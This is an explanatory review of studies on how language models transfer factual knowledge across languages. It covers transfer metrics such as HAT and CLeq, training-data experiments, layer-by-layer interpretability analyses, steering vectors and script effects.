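In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, published in June 2026, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues report ECLeKTic results for 20 models. They argue that the transfer score is a poor measure of progress because it rises with accuracy in the source language, even when the language of the question matters at least as much as before.

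Suppose a model gets a question right half the time in German and half the time in Hindi, at random. After a correct German answer, its Hindi answer is still wrong half the time. The transfer score for this question is 50%, although the language makes no difference. More generally, let $S$ be the share of attempts at a question that succeed in the source language and $T$ the share that succeed in the target language. The expected transfer score is

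$$\text{transfer} = \frac{E[S\,T]}{E[S]}$$

where $E$ is the average over questions. If $T = S$ for every question and the success rates lie evenly between 0 and 1, this equals $\tfrac{1}{3} \div \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 67%. A model that favours neither language can therefore seem to lose a third of its facts between them. (*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes most of the gap between languages to this kind of response variance.)

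Bajpai and colleagues propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score instead. They ask each question ten times in every language and fit the line $T = mS$ to the success rates. The HAT score is the slope $m$ as a percentage, so a score of 100 means the success rates are equal on average. The table shows both scores for some of the models, with their accuracy in the target languages.

| Model | Accuracy in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
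|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0% | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5% | 80.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 32.1% | 48.2 |

The best transfer score has risen from 67% to 78% since early 2025, though the two studies used different prompts and graders. Much of the improvement seems to come from greater factual knowledge. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose by 12 points and the HAT score by only 3, which is within the margin of error. The two GPT-OSS models show the same pattern.

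Reasoning before answering has a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 81.7 with its reasoning mode on and 60.4 with it off. Script still mattered. Across all models, the average HAT score was 79.1 when the source and target languages shared a script and 61.7 when they did not.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, while newer models have nearly closed the gap on tests of mathematics and academic reasoning. "Stalled" seems too strong, because the median HAT score on ECLeKTic was 65 for models whose training data ended before January 2025 and 75 for those whose data ended later. This was a simple split of the models, but the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The newer group's score is still well below the 98 it reached in mathematics, which suggests that recalling facts across languages is harder for current models than reasoning across them.

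### Removing facts from the training text

All these tests rely on guesses about what was in a model's training data. Researchers can avoid this by training models themselves. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed particular facts. If the model then gave one of those facts correctly in Persian, it must have learned it from English text or guessed.

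The researchers chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. In the mildest version of the experiment, they deleted every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the answer ("Einstein" and "Princeton"). In the strictest, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus missing a similar amount of random text, none of which mentioned the subjects or answers.

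To limit guessing, the team asked the model to choose between the correct answer and four plausible alternatives. For an Iranian writer's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers were other large Iranian cities. When the alternatives were random, the model could often answer correctly just by associating a Persian name with Iran, which made transfer look much better than it was.

With the strictest deletion and the plausible alternatives, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. The milder deletion did not remove all traces of a fact. Frequency in the English text also mattered a great deal. Facts about Persian subjects were much rarer in English and hardly transferred, though the most common of them transferred moderately well. A user who asks in Persian about Persian culture therefore can't count on English training text to supply facts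 missing from the Persian text.

### Adding invented facts

The most controlled evidence comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They made up 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and added them to the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This let them control how often each fact appeared in each language.

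For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts per language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, each with a different combination of exposures in the two languages (0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each). They then trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and tested every fact in both languages with four-option questions.

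To find out how much an exposure in one language helps in the other, the team fitted a regression over all the facts. For a fact $f$ tested in language $A$, it is

$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_A$ is the gain in accuracy from one exposure in the language of the test, and $\beta_B$ is the gain from one exposure in the other language. The cross-lingual equivalence score, or CLeq, is their ratio:

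$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer in English as much as reading it in English does, and 0% means that reading it in Arabic does not help at all. Because the score is a ratio, learning all facts better does not by itself raise it.

In the 360-million-parameter model, fitted accuracy on English questions rose by 49 percentage points per 1,000 English exposures and 0.3 points per 1,000 Arabic exposures, a ratio of 0.64%. Averaged over both directions, CLeq was 0.9%, so a hundred exposures in the other language raised accuracy about as much as one native exposure. For English and Russian, CLeq was 1.9%. In the 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model, it was 5.9%, or about 17 foreign exposures for one native exposure.

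Training on Arabic did help the small model predict English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone. Something useful had therefore transferred between the languages, even though most of the new facts had not.

Gaber and colleagues also tried two common ways to align languages during training. In the first, they replaced some words in the training documents with their translations. The best of nine settings reached a CLeq of 2.2%. In the second, called activation alignment, they penalized the model when its internal states for matching English and Arabic passages differed. The best version reached only 2.5%, which is within the noise of the 0.9% baseline.

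The alignment result is a reason not to equate similar states with shared facts, but it does not rule out that better alignment methods could work. The team matched passages by their relative position in a document and its translation, so some pairs probably differed in content. They also left the invented facts out of the aligned text, so the experiment tested whether general alignment would help with new facts.

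### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and the subjects people write about. Gaber and colleagues tested whether separate tokens alone could produce the barrier by training models on two "languages" that were both English. They made a second copy of the vocabulary with its own token numbers. If "spice" was token 500 in the first copy, its number in the second was 500 plus the size of the original vocabulary. Every sentence had the same structure in both copies, but nothing directly showed the model that the two tokens for "spice" were related.

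Facts did not transfer between the copies. CLeq was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one. It was also about zero (−0.1%) when both copies used the same documents apart from the invented facts. The small negative values are noise around zero and don't show that one copy harmed the other.

The team then compared the embeddings of the two copies. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. On CKA, the measure of overall similarity from the previous section, the two sets of embeddings in the small model scored 0.68, where 0 is chance. But the average cosine between the two embeddings of the same word was only 0.012. The model had arranged English words in much the same way in both copies without aligning the two arrangements. Two languages can therefore have a similar overall structure while the model shares almost no new facts between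 them. This comparison covers only embeddings, so it doesn't measure how similar the middle layers were.

Next, Gaber and colleagues forced the two embeddings of each word to share some of their numbers, a technique called embedding tying. CLeq was 8.6% with 20% of the numbers shared, 82.7% with 50%, and 95.8% with 90%. A high CLeq therefore required the embeddings to share a substantial portion of their numbers, but not all of them.

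Other kinds of link also worked. When the two copies fully shared only the most frequent 2% of their tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text, CLeq was 59.9%. When each pair of embeddings started with identical values but could change freely during training, CLeq was 78.6%.

These experiments show that separate tokens are enough to prevent models of this kind from sharing facts between languages, but not that tokens are the main obstacle between real languages. Replacing words with their counterparts in 60% of the documents raised CLeq to 71.8% for the two copies of English, but word replacement never raised it above 2.2% for English and Arabic. Arabic must present further difficulties, perhaps because its words rarely match English words one to one.

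### Writing Arabic with English tokens

To test the role of tokens in real languages, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a large machine-made dictionary, or spelled it in Latin letters if the dictionary didn't include it. They kept the Arabic word order and grammar, so a phrase meaning "the small boy" became "the boy the small". The process is reversible, so a user could still read and write ordinary Arabic.

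The team calls this word-wise translation. They also ran a control with a shuffled dictionary, which replaced each Arabic word with an unrelated English word.

| Languages and model size | Ordinary tokens | Word-wise translation | Shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% | not tested |
| English–Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |

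Word-wise translation clearly beat both ordinary tokens and the shuffled dictionary. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%. Sharing tokens therefore helps only when they have similar meanings in both languages.

One objection is that the dictionary gives the model translation information that the ordinary English–Arabic model never had. Gaber and colleagues describe the converted text as Arabic in a different writing system, but it also contains millions of translation decisions. The word-replacement experiment partly answers this objection, because it used a version of the same dictionary and had almost no effect. Access to translations was therefore not enough, and the improvement seems to require that the two languages use the same tokens for the same meanings.

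Even so, most of the barrier remained. A foreign exposure was still worth only 12.6% of a native one, so the model needed about eight foreign exposures to match one native exposure. The benefit also differed by direction. Arabic exposures were worth 17.9% of a native exposure for English questions, while English exposures were worth only 7.3% for Arabic questions. The word-wise translation result is evidence that tokens contribute to the barrier between English and Arabic, but not that they account for most of it.

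### How far the CLeq results extend

The experiments used two model sizes, both far smaller than current commercial models, and one training run per setting. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the larger model's higher score could be partly chance. These intervals reflect variation between facts, and results from a second training run might differ further. The evidence for a difference between word-wise translation and ordinary tokens is stronger, since their scores in the small model differed by 11.7 points on the same facts, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.1.

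The invented facts were also simple, each giving one entity one property. The team repeated the main experiments with invented facts about people who had common names and got similar results. They did not test facts that require several steps of reasoning, or questions of judgment such as moral verdicts, where it is unclear what it would mean to count exposures.

The exact scores depend heavily on the regression's assumption that every exposure adds the same amount. In fact, accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues tried a curved alternative:

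$$\text{acc}_A(f) = a \log\big(N_A(f) + \alpha N_B(f) + 1\big) + b$$

In this equation, $\alpha$ is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth. The curve fitted the data better than the straight line but gave much lower English–Arabic scores. In the small model, the baseline fell from 0.9% to 0.15% and word-wise translation from 12.6% to 0.49%. Both methods mostly rank the settings in the same order. The team prefer the straight line because the curve's three parameters can compensate for one another, which makes $\alpha$ hard to estimate. The "hundred to one" ratio therefore depends on the linear fit, and the true ratio could be considerably higher.

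CLeq scores of a few percent can be consistent with Gemini 3 Flash's 78% transfer score on ECLeKTic, because CLeq measures the value of a single exposure, while ECLeKTic measures whether the model eventually produces the answer. At a CLeq of 5.9%, a thousand foreign exposures would be worth 59 native ones, which might be enough for a model to answer a question. Gemini 3 Flash is also a fully trained commercial model that can reason before it answers, and its training data may have included some of the ECLeKTic facts in the target languages.

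Gaber and colleagues conclude that their models learned facts separately in each language and so used capacity to store them twice. Their measurements are consistent with that, but accuracy alone cannot prove it, because a model would score just as low if it had stored a fact from Arabic text in a form it could not retrieve when asked in English.

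## Why a question in another language may not reach a stored fact

Low accuracy in a target language can mean that the model never stored a fact or that it stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. ECLeKTic found that Gemini answered more questions correctly when the prompt named the source language, which suggests that some facts are stored but not retrieved. Researchers have to trace how the model processes a question layer by layer to find where retrieval fails.

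### Subject, relation and answer

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with 28 layers. They wrote 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish as unfinished sentences, such as "The main religion in Thailand is". Each fact has a subject (Thailand), a relation (main religion) and an answer (Buddhism).

Earlier research on English models divides recall into three steps. In the early layers, the model gathers information about the subject at the subject's tokens. In the middle layers, attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, bring the subject and the relation to the last token. The model then extracts the answer. In one example, the top-ranked word in the logit lens changes from "religion" to "Buddhism" at this step.

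Lu and colleagues tested when information about the subject and relation reaches the last token by blocking that token's attention to those words, about six layers at a time. Blocking it between layers 10 and 20 made the model much less likely to give its original prediction. The pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts, so the model seems to transfer this information in the same layers in all six languages.

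The step seems to work less often outside English. At layer 16, the English relation word or a close synonym ranked first at the last token in 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in other languages. This measure counts only English words, so it would miss a relation that the model represented in Chinese or in a form the lens cannot decode. The model also answered about 61% of English questions correctly, so a correct answer does not require a visible relation word.

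The share of prompts for which the right English answer ranked first began to rise at layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, and it was much higher for English prompts. The attention heads at layer 15 often produced the answer directly for English prompts, but less often for prompts in the other languages.

The team also ran a causal test. For each type of relation, they identified the five attention heads that mattered most for correct English answers, then disabled them while the model processed prompts in other languages. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions the model had previously answered correctly. This is good evidence that successful recall in French or Korean relies on some of the same heads as recall in English.

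Disabling the heads made almost no difference on questions the model already got wrong. Lu and colleagues conclude that these prompts had failed to activate the English recall mechanism. That is plausible, but the heads would also contribute little if the weights did not contain the fact.

How the model recognizes the subject is the least understood step. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and the study does not show how the model connects a name written in Korean to what it learned about the same person from English text.

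### What the 78.3% includes

The model answered 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly. Lu and colleagues found that the right English answer ranked first at layer 21 in 21.7% of the errors. In these cases, the model seems to have recalled the answer and then lost it during conversion. They treat the other 78.3% as failures of recall.

The 78.3% figure is not the share of errors caused by asking in the wrong language, because the team did not restrict the set to facts the model gets right in English. English accuracy was 61.3% on the half of the data reserved for testing. If that rate holds for the full set, the model gets about 185 of the 477 facts wrong in English too.

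Those 185 facts account for about 920 of the non-English prompts, so up to 63% of the 1,470 recall failures could concern facts that the model also misses in English. At least 550 or so, or 29% of all errors, must concern facts it gets right in English. The true share is probably closer to 29% than to 78%, since a model that misses a fact in English will seldom produce the English answer from a Korean prompt.

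The split between recall failures and conversion failures also depends on which layer the researchers read. At layers 21 to 25, they found the right English answer in 22% to 25% of the errors. At layer 26 they found it in 51%, which would make conversion failures about as common as recall failures. The grading may have contributed to this jump, because any token that appeared inside the English answer counted as correct, even a short fragment.

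The model doesn't seem to need to produce an English answer before answering in another language. In 24% of the correct replies, the English answer was not ranked first at layer 21. It may have ranked first at another layer, or the model may have reached the target-language answer without it.

Some of the prompts were also poorly worded. In the examples Lu and colleagues published, the Japanese and Korean prompts about classifying an elephant are complete sentences, roughly "Elephants are biologically classified." A model is unlikely to continue either sentence with "mammal". About a tenth of the facts are animal classifications, so wording like this could have lowered scores in those two languages even if the model retrieved the fact.

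### A vector that prompts recall

Solved examples placed before a question often help a model recognise the task. When Lu and colleagues gave the model five examples before each non-English question, the relation word and the right English answer appeared more often in the middle layers. They then tried to produce the same effect without the examples.

They ran the training prompts with five examples each and averaged the hidden states of the last token at layer 3. This average, $\bar h_3$, is the recall vector. For a new question without examples, they added it at the same layer, with a strength of 2 that had worked best on a separate validation set:

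$$h_3 \leftarrow h_3 + 2\,\bar h_3$$

They used the same vector for every question, whatever its language or relation. The table gives the results on the test questions.

| Language of the question | Right English answer formed, before | Right English answer formed, with vector | Final accuracy, before | Final accuracy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17.9% | 41.8% | 2.4% | 36.3% |
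| Japanese | 11.7% | 50.0% | 6.5% | 31.5% |
| Korean | 19.0% | 43.6% | 10.5% | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 46.0% | 66.4% | 36.2% | 54.0% |
| French | 53.6% | 56.4% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| English | 56.1% | 68.2% | 61.3% | 72.2% |

Average accuracy outside English rose from 20.1% to 39.4%. One vector cannot contain hundreds of answers, so most of the facts it recovered must already have been in the weights. The vector could still have made lucky guesses more likely, because answers such as "mammal" recur. But combining it with a second vector that targets conversion also helped with types of relation that the team had left out when computing the vectors, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

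The behavior of the attention heads supports this reading. Adding the recall vector made the heads that matter for English more active. Disabling those heads then reduced performance on questions where doing so had previously made almost no difference. The five solved examples had the same effect on the heads and raised accuracy more than the vector did.

But English accuracy also rose, by 11 points, so much of the improvement had nothing to do with the language barrier. An unfinished sentence can continue in many ways, and the vector may work partly by steering the model toward a short factual answer. The vector closed only about a fifth of the average gap between English and the other languages, which shrank from 41 points to 33.

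The intervention hardly helped French, and even without it the model formed the right English answer almost as often from French prompts as from English ones. The large deficits were in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. French may look better on this measure because many answers are spelled the same in French and English, and the lens does not distinguish between the two languages when they share a word.

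### Larger models move away from English

Llama-3.2-3B is small, and the route through English that Lu and colleagues describe may matter less in larger models. Lim and colleagues compared three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, two model families released in 2024. They used three multiple-choice tests: Belebele for reading comprehension in 122 languages, mMMLU for academic knowledge in 15, and mHellaSwag for common sense in 10.

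At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the language of the question with that of their English translations:

$$r_\ell = \log \frac{p_\ell(\text{options in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{options in English})}$$

A positive $r_\ell$ means that layer $\ell$ favours the language of the question, and a negative one means that it favours English. In the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma and the 3B version of Qwen, the first layers favoured the question's language and the middle layers favoured English, before the ratio rose again towards the end. Larger models gave more weight to the question's language in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's language outweighed English from layer 22 of 46.

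Lim and colleagues found a similar difference in the hidden states of 50 Belebele questions. When they reduced the states to two dimensions, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38 of Gemma 2 9B. In the 27B model, the languages overlapped only partially, between layers 14 and 26, and the states then formed tighter clusters by language. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a two-dimensional picture leaves out most of a hidden state, but it is consistent with the lens results, which also showed the larger model separating languages earlier.

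The larger models were more accurate, but their consistency improved little relative to their size. Lim and colleagues suggest that models with more capacity can store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. This would explain how accuracy can rise while answers remain inconsistent across languages.

If moving away from English causes inconsistency, answers in languages with a high $r$ should also agree less with answers in other languages. The table gives the correlation across languages between the average log ratio and consistency, which the hypothesis predicts will be negative.

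| Model | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.5 (not significant) | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.9 |

On mMMLU, the correlation weakens with size in both model families, but 15 languages are too few to tell whether a correlation of −0.4 is real or due to chance. Belebele provides stronger evidence because it covers many more languages. On that benchmark, Qwen's correlation weakened from −0.4 at 3B to −0.2 at 7B and 0.0 at 32B. On mHellaSwag, it stayed at −0.9, so the correlation doesn't weaken with scale on every benchmark.

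None of these correlations establishes a cause, because languages also differ in script and in how much text the models trained on, and either could affect both the log ratio and the answers. Steering tests causation more directly. As described earlier, pushing hidden states towards English made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more consistent but helped larger models less.

Adding the direction worked best in the middle layers, and on Belebele the largest gains were in low-scoring languages that use the Latin script. Lim and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker in large models either because those models had less room to improve or because their hidden states had become too complex for a single added direction to correct. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

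Reading comprehension also differs from recall. Belebele supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a wrong reply does not mean that the model failed to reach a stored fact. mMMLU is the most relevant of the three tests for recall, though many of its questions also require reasoning.

### Names that change script

Lu and colleagues also tried to get around the barrier by having Llama-3.2-3B translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This worked less well than their vectors because errors accumulated over the three steps.

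One Chinese question was about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris*. The Chinese title is also the name of the cathedral, and the model translated the question as one about the building and answered "Latin" instead of "French". In another question, it translated the Māori language as "the Moli language", which does not exist, and could not name the language family. The model may well have stored both facts, but it mistranslated the subject of each question.

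Mistakes of this kind are more likely when a name is written in a different script. "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Indonesian but is spelled by sound in Japanese and Hindi. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested how much this matters in five open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: GPT-OSS-120B, Olmo-3.1-32B, GLM-4.5-Air and two sizes of Qwen3.

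The models answered the questions in ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, both of which ask about local facts with a known source language. The team then fitted a regression to each benchmark. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{correct} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{reading} + \beta_2\,\text{same script} + \beta_3\,\text{same family} + \beta_4\,\text{same language} + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here "reading" is the model's Belebele score in the language of the question, and the other three variables compare that language with the source language. The omitted terms adjust for the model and the source language. Controlling for the Belebele score separates difficulty understanding a language from difficulty recalling facts when asked in it.

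A shared script between the question and the source language raised the probability of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points on MultiLoKo. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language itself had a significant effect after the regression controlled for script and reading ability. By this estimate, a model that reads German and Indonesian equally well can recall a fact from a German source about as easily in Indonesian as in German.

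The size of the script effect is less certain. Bandarkar and colleagues report raw ECLeKTic scores by script for three models, and accuracy was only 6 to 7 points higher when the scripts matched, about half the regression's estimate. The regression's coefficients also imply an average ECLeKTic accuracy of about 45%, but those three models scored between 21% and 28% in the raw results. The regression therefore seems to use different runs or scoring.

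Part of the difference may also come from the benchmarks. An obscure name may have no agreed spelling in another script, and a translator may choose one that no reader would recognise. Even a model with perfect recall might then fail the question.

All five models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, though Qwen3 and GLM sometimes reasoned in Chinese when the question was in Chinese. Reasoning in English does not remove the script barrier, because the model must first reconstruct the subject's English name from its spelling in another script. If it gets the name wrong, the rest of its reasoning is about the wrong entity.

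### Supplying the original name

If lost names cause the problem, giving a model the original name should help most when the scripts differ. Bandarkar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the important names in the source-language version of each question. They made three of the models begin their reasoning with a sentence that included those names. In a control condition, the models began with the same words without the names, which separated the effect of the names from the effect of the wording.

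On ECLeKTic, the original names raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. In the larger Qwen3 model, the gains were 2.5 points and zero, respectively. Unlike the regression, this experiment compares answers to the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. However, an original name can also hint at the source language, and Goldman and colleagues found that naming that language alone improves recall.

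Across the three models, accuracy in the control condition was about 6.5 points lower when the scripts differed. Supplying the names reduced the gap to about 5 points, roughly three-quarters of its original size. The connection between a name and its original spelling is one cause of the script barrier, but other causes must account for most of it.

Shared tokens may explain some of the rest. Languages with the same script often share pieces of words, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this makes recall easier. In experiments by Gaber and colleagues, however, shared tokens helped only when they had similar meanings in both languages. Names fit that condition better than most words, because a name spelled the same way in two languages usually refers to the same thing.

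Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach two of the models to consider what a name might originally have been. They used Gemini to write sample questions with this kind of reasoning, then had each model rewrite the reasoning in its own style. One sample question, in Hungarian, is about when "Dzeelda" came out, and the reasoning is that this probably means the video game series *Zelda*. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B on 599 examples and the smaller Qwen3 model on 387. They wanted to change how the models reasoned, not teach them facts. They quickly checked some samples and found valid answers, but correctness was not important to them.

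Qwen3's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, with gains of 1.2 points for questions in non-Latin scripts and 0.7 points for those in the Latin script. Gains this small could partly reflect variation between runs, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that answers to individual questions varied more in languages with little training text. Still, the increase suggests that some facts were already in the weights and that the models had failed to retrieve them because they weren't using the right name.

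### When no fact has to be retrieved

School mathematics problems state all the numbers needed to solve them, so a model can fail in another language without failing to recall a fact. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (October 2026), Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues measured how much performance on such problems differs between languages. They wrote 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each template by changing details such as names and numbers. They adapted currencies and units to each language but kept the underlying calculation the same.

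The team tested open models of many sizes, some with reasoning both on and off, and modelled the odds of a correct answer. The largest difference between languages came from how much text exists in each. The team estimated this from the number of pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of web text. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 (a rise of 0.77 in log-odds).

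Reasoning improved results overall and narrowed this gap, because it helped more in languages with less text (its interaction with the amount of text was −0.20). Larger models also had a smaller gap. Reasoning seemed to help slightly more in languages whose grammar differs more from that of English, but this extra benefit disappeared under a different statistical model. Distance from English is also hard to separate from tokenization here, because the models split text in distant languages into more tokens.

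Misreading the problem does not fully explain the gap. Enevoldsen and colleagues checked which numbers from the correct solutions appeared in the models' working. One standard deviation more text raised the log-odds of a correct number appearing by 0.32 for numbers given in the problem, 0.45 for intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. Part of the effect on the final answer reflects formatting, because answers that the grading program could not find counted as wrong. The models were instructed to put the answer in a box, and compliance ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

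Reasoning also improves factual recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much higher HAT score with reasoning switched on. But the models in the study by Bandarkar and colleagues all reasoned before answering and still did worse when the scripts differed. Each correct step in a mathematics problem brings the solution closer, but a model asked who dubs Brad Pitt into German usually can't work out the answer if it can't retrieve the voice actor's name by translating the subject, trying other spellings or considering where the name might come from.

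## How the last layers turn a right answer into a wrong one

A model can recall the right answer and still output a wrong one if an error occurs in the last layers, which convert the answer into the language of the reply. This seems to have happened when LLaMA2 answered the Canada question with "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa".

### Following the answer through the layers

To trace errors like this one, Wang and colleagues built KLAR, the set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages that they also used to compare hidden states. The facts cover 20 relations, such as capital, continent and native language, and come from BMLAMA, a dataset by Qi and colleagues. In BMLAMA the answer often falls in the middle of a sentence, and models that write from left to right can't use the words after it, so the team rewrote each fact as a question followed by "The answer is:". They also dropped relations with several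 correct answers, such as which country borders another.

The logit lens gives the rank of the right answer at each layer, both in the language of the question and in English translation. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, both ranks improved from about layer 12 to layer 28. After that, the English answer fell while the target-language answer continued to rise. In BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers, the two ranks diverged at layer 19. Hidden states for the same fact in different languages also stop resembling each other at these layers, so conversion into the target language starts at the same point by both measures.

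The team then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. In the middle layers, these resembled the successful cases, with the right answer rising in both languages. In the last layers, a wrong word in the target language overtook the right one. In individual examples from LLaMA2, the right English answer often ranked first before this happened, as in a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany and a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands.

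A model that only lacked the Chinese word for Ottawa might misspell the name or leave it in English, but the missing word wouldn't explain why it answers "Toronto". Some of the published examples have an obvious rival answer, as with Bonn, the capital of West Germany, and Berlin, the capital of Germany today. The last layers may therefore be selecting between candidate answers as well as changing the language. Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the target language, so their curves can't show whether its English form was already a close second in the middle layers.

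They call conversion the main point of failure but do not report what share of errors follow this pattern. Their curves average over all languages and relations, and the average could look the same even if many individual errors began earlier.

KLAR also has flaws. GPT-3.5 wrote and translated the question templates, and the team checked the translations by hand only in Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. One published error is a French question about the capital of Medina, which is itself a city. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) later built a new, fact-checked dataset from KLAR, with seven relations in six languages.

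Some of the remaining relations allow more than one answer. LLaMA2 gave the expected occupation only 36% of the time, but many people have had more than one occupation. Manev sampled answers from four newer models, including Gemma 3 12B, and found that answers about occupations differed between languages about three times as much as answers about capitals. When the answers in two languages are both acceptable, the difference reflects a preference, not a failure of recall or conversion.

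### Skipping the last two layers

If the last layers introduce errors, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a linear shortcut, a simple function that predicts the final hidden state $h_N$ directly from the state at an earlier layer $n$:

$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b, \qquad W = E\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_n}\right], \qquad b = E\left[h_N - \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_n}h_n\right]$$

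Here $F$ is the computation of the skipped layers, and $\partial F/\partial h_n$ describes how the final state responds to small changes in $h_n$. $E$ is an average over questions the model answered correctly, 25 for each relation. This kind of approximation tends to underestimate the change, and the factor $\beta$ corrects for that. The team fitted one shortcut per language to capture what the last layers do when conversion works. They then applied it to all questions, including those the model had got wrong.

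| Model and languages | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with shortcut | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, all 12 languages | 71.47% | 76.08% | 4.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, English | 81.41% | 85.06% | 3.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, the other 11 | 70.6% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| BLOOM-560M, all 7 languages | 43.24% | 51.67% | 8.4 |
| BLOOM-560M, English | 46.81% | 58.24% | 11.4 |
| BLOOM-560M, the other 6 | 42.6% | 50.6% | 7.9 |

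With the shortcut, accuracy rose in every language, and so did the overlap of correct answers between languages. But in LLaMA2, English gained almost as much as the other languages, so its lead over their average shrank by only one point. In BLOOM, English gained the most, and its lead grew from 4 to 8 points. BLOOM's middle layers mix several languages, so English answers may need some conversion there too, but that doesn't clearly explain why English gained the most. The shortcut seems mainly to correct a problem in the last layers that affects all languages.

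It also skips only part of the conversion. The team tried starting points as early as layer 20 in LLaMA2 and layer 12 in BLOOM, but the best were layers 30 and 21, two layers after the English and target-language ranks diverge. Starting earlier may have worked less well because a linear function can't replace that many layers, or because most of the conversion was working correctly.

The gains may also be somewhat inflated. For each language, Wang and colleagues searched about a thousand combinations of settings for the highest accuracy, then evaluated the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to fit it. In BLOOM, accuracy on questions about continents rose by 37 points, far more than for any other relation. There are few continents, so a method that merely favours common answers could do well on those questions.

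One of the comparison methods shows how much the last layers normally contribute. It translates the logit lens's top-ranked words at LLaMA2's layer 30 into the target language. Even in English, where no translation is needed, it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 81% for the full model. Part of this gap is probably because a top-ranked token can be just a fragment of a name. Still, the result suggests that the last layers are not mainly a source of errors. The shortcut is good evidence for the narrower claim that the state at layer 30 sometimes contains enough information for a right answer that the last two layers then fail to produce.

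### Asking for the translation outright

Lu and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.2-3B can translate many answers that it fails to convert during recall, so not knowing the right word may explain only some of its conversion failures. They gave the model the English answers to their factual questions and asked for translations, such as the Spanish for "mammal". It got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when it had to answer the factual questions in the same languages.

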